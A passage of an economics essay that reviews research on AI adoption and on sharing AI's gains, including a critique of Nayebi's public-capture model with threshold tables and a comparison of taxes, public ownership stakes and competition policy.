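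Capabilities have improved much faster than adoption. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI has made rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check. But they see a growing gap between its performance on these and on open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers by leading AI agents. One round of tests is weak evidence about next year's models, and Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly.

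So far the adoption evidence favors Narayanan and Kapoor. Programmers also write much more code with AI but release only a little more software, which looks like the kind of bottleneck Narayanan and Kapoor describe. But all of this evidence concerns AI that needs people to work with it. A bakery may take ten years to reorganize around AI, but that delay will not protect it if a new company with almost no staff can open next door and undercut it. The startups that nearly doubled their revenue without wanting more staff are a small sign that this could happen. Licensing rules, customers' habits and the shortage of good locations would slow such companies, though probably less in software than in baking.

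The slow view is also useful for diffusion programs. According to Brookings, many small American firms report that AI is "not applicable" to their business. Some are surely right, but others may never have seen an example from a firm like theirs, and an adviser can show them one.

### How much a government would have to capture

If AI does make its owners very rich, a government could tax them and share the money. Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, estimates how capable AI would have to become before the United States could pay for a transfer worth 11 percent of GDP, or $12,000 a year for each adult, out of the income of AI's owners. Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, uses this as a yardstick and does not recommend it. The model assumes that AI can do 42 percent of tasks, that no new tasks appear, and that running AI costs 60 cents of every dollar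 it earns. The government takes a fraction of the rest, which Nayebi calls public capture. The required capability is proportional to

(transfer ÷ (public capture × (1 − costs)))^0.66

where the transfer is a share of GDP. Doubling public capture therefore cuts the required capability by 37 percent. At 14.5 percent, which is roughly the effective federal tax on American corporations, AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive as today's automation at the tasks it can do. At 33 percent, 3.2 times would be enough. Nayebi concludes that a moderate rise in public capture can replace a lot of growth in capability, and that going on to full public ownership would add less. The table gives Nayebi's thresholds, extends the formula to full public capture, and works out how much of GDP AI's owners would have to earn before costs.

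| Public capture | Based on | Capability needed | AI owners' income needed, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | UAE corporate tax | 7.7× | 306% |
| 14.5% | U.S. federal corporate tax | 5.6× | 190% |
| 20.6% | Swedish corporate tax | 4.4× | 133% |
| 29.7% | Japanese tax on large firms | 3.5× | 93% |
| 33% | Nayebi's benchmark | 3.2× | 83% |
| 100% | Full public ownership | 1.6× | 28% |

The first three rows are impossible, because the last column has AI's owners earning more than the whole of GDP. At the American rate, the government collects 14.5 percent of the 40 cents left from each dollar, or 5.8 cents. That could never pay for a transfer of 11 percent of GDP, however capable AI became. The model is also flawed because its main equation has total output falling as capability rises, if the amounts of machinery and labor are fixed. The multiples are therefore better read as a measure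 of how far income has moved to AI's owners.

Nayebi's main conclusion holds, and is even stronger than the headline numbers imply, because at low public capture no amount of AI progress would be enough. The numbers are very uncertain because the American rate leaves out state and dividend taxes, and AI's running costs may fall well below 60 percent. A smaller transfer of 5 percent of GDP would need a capability of 3.3 times at the current rate, or 1.9 times at a rate of 33 percent.

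Nayebi also finds that opening AI markets to competition can shrink the profits available to tax. AI companies that make $40 billion in profit on $100 billion of sales, and pay a third of that profit in tax, would pay about $13 billion. If new competitors force them to cut prices until half the profit is gone, the government loses about $7 billion, but customers save $20 billion. Lost tax revenue is therefore a poor reason to protect a monopoly, and Nayebi does not argue for protecting one. If 1 percent of businesses do 80 percent of the buying, as Kharazian estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, those businesses would get $16 billion of the savings, at least until their own competitors made them pass it on.

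### Which share each policy can move

| Policy | Firms that use AI | Their customers | AI suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion program | Can move gains from large firms to small ones | Prices fall sooner if many firms adopt | Usually earn more, because they gain customers |
| Tax on AI profits | Little direct effect | Gain only if the government spends the money on them | Keep less after tax |
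| Public ownership stakes | Little direct effect | Gain only if the government pays out the returns | Earn the same, but the public owns part of it |
| Competition policy and open-weight models | Pay less for AI, heavy users most of all | Gain as firms pass on the savings | Earn less before tax |

A government can tax the suppliers' share directly, but companies can move profits abroad through licensing fees and cloud contracts. Taxing these profits is hardest for a country that only imports AI, because the profits from its citizens' use of AI may appear in another country's accounts. Nayebi's remedies include taxing payments at the border and making large AI vendors disclose more about their contracts.

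Public ownership can raise money even where taxes are low. Abu Dhabi has large state investment funds, and Singapore's government may spend up to half of the expected long-run returns on its reserves. Norway put revenue from oil that its government already had a claim on into a public fund, but no government starts with a claim on a frontier developer's shares. A government that buys them at the market price pays today's shareholders for the profits that investors already expect, and gains only if AI earns more than that. Such a fund still works as insurance, because it would grow most in the scenarios where workers lose most. To capture the expected profits as well, a government would need to get shares or royalties in exchange for something it controls, such as land or power for data centers.

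Competition policy is the only one of the four that lowers what suppliers earn and passes the difference directly to buyers. It would reduce the income of the owners of computing power much less, since a data center in a perfectly competitive market still earns a normal return on a very large investment.

### Spreading gains before or after tax

Advocates of AI extension want people to earn more in the first place. Some economists have proposed ways to do this even if AI no longer needs human partners. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. In Korinek and Suh's model, a society can keep wages growing by slowing automation or by reserving enough jobs, such as priest and judge, for people. Slower automation would help workers considerably, but it would reduce the economy's output by a growing fraction.

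The case for these approaches is partly political. Property is harder to take away than transfers, which a legislature can cut in next year's budget and whose recipients have little bargaining power. But ordinary savers have often been unable to buy a stake in AI. Trammell and Patel complain that the sultan of Oman could invest in Elon Musk's AI company when Americans' retirement accounts could not. Savers have had more access since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but early investors had already made most of their gains by then.

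Trammell and Patel prefer redistribution. They argue that under full automation, a steeply progressive global tax on capital will be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme, unless the rich become far more generous than they have ever been. Growiec and colleagues also rely on redistribution. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* partly supports this approach, finding that in the long run a government should tax capital more heavily than labor and pay the difference to workers.

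A heavy tax on capital before full automation could leave workers worse off, because in Korinek and Suh's model investment in machines raises wages while there are still tasks only people can do. After full automation, wages no longer depend on investment in the same way, and workers would need the tax revenue far more. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) recommends policy that adapts as it becomes clearer which scenario is coming. A government could do this by passing a law now that automatically raises the tax on capital if labor's share of income falls.
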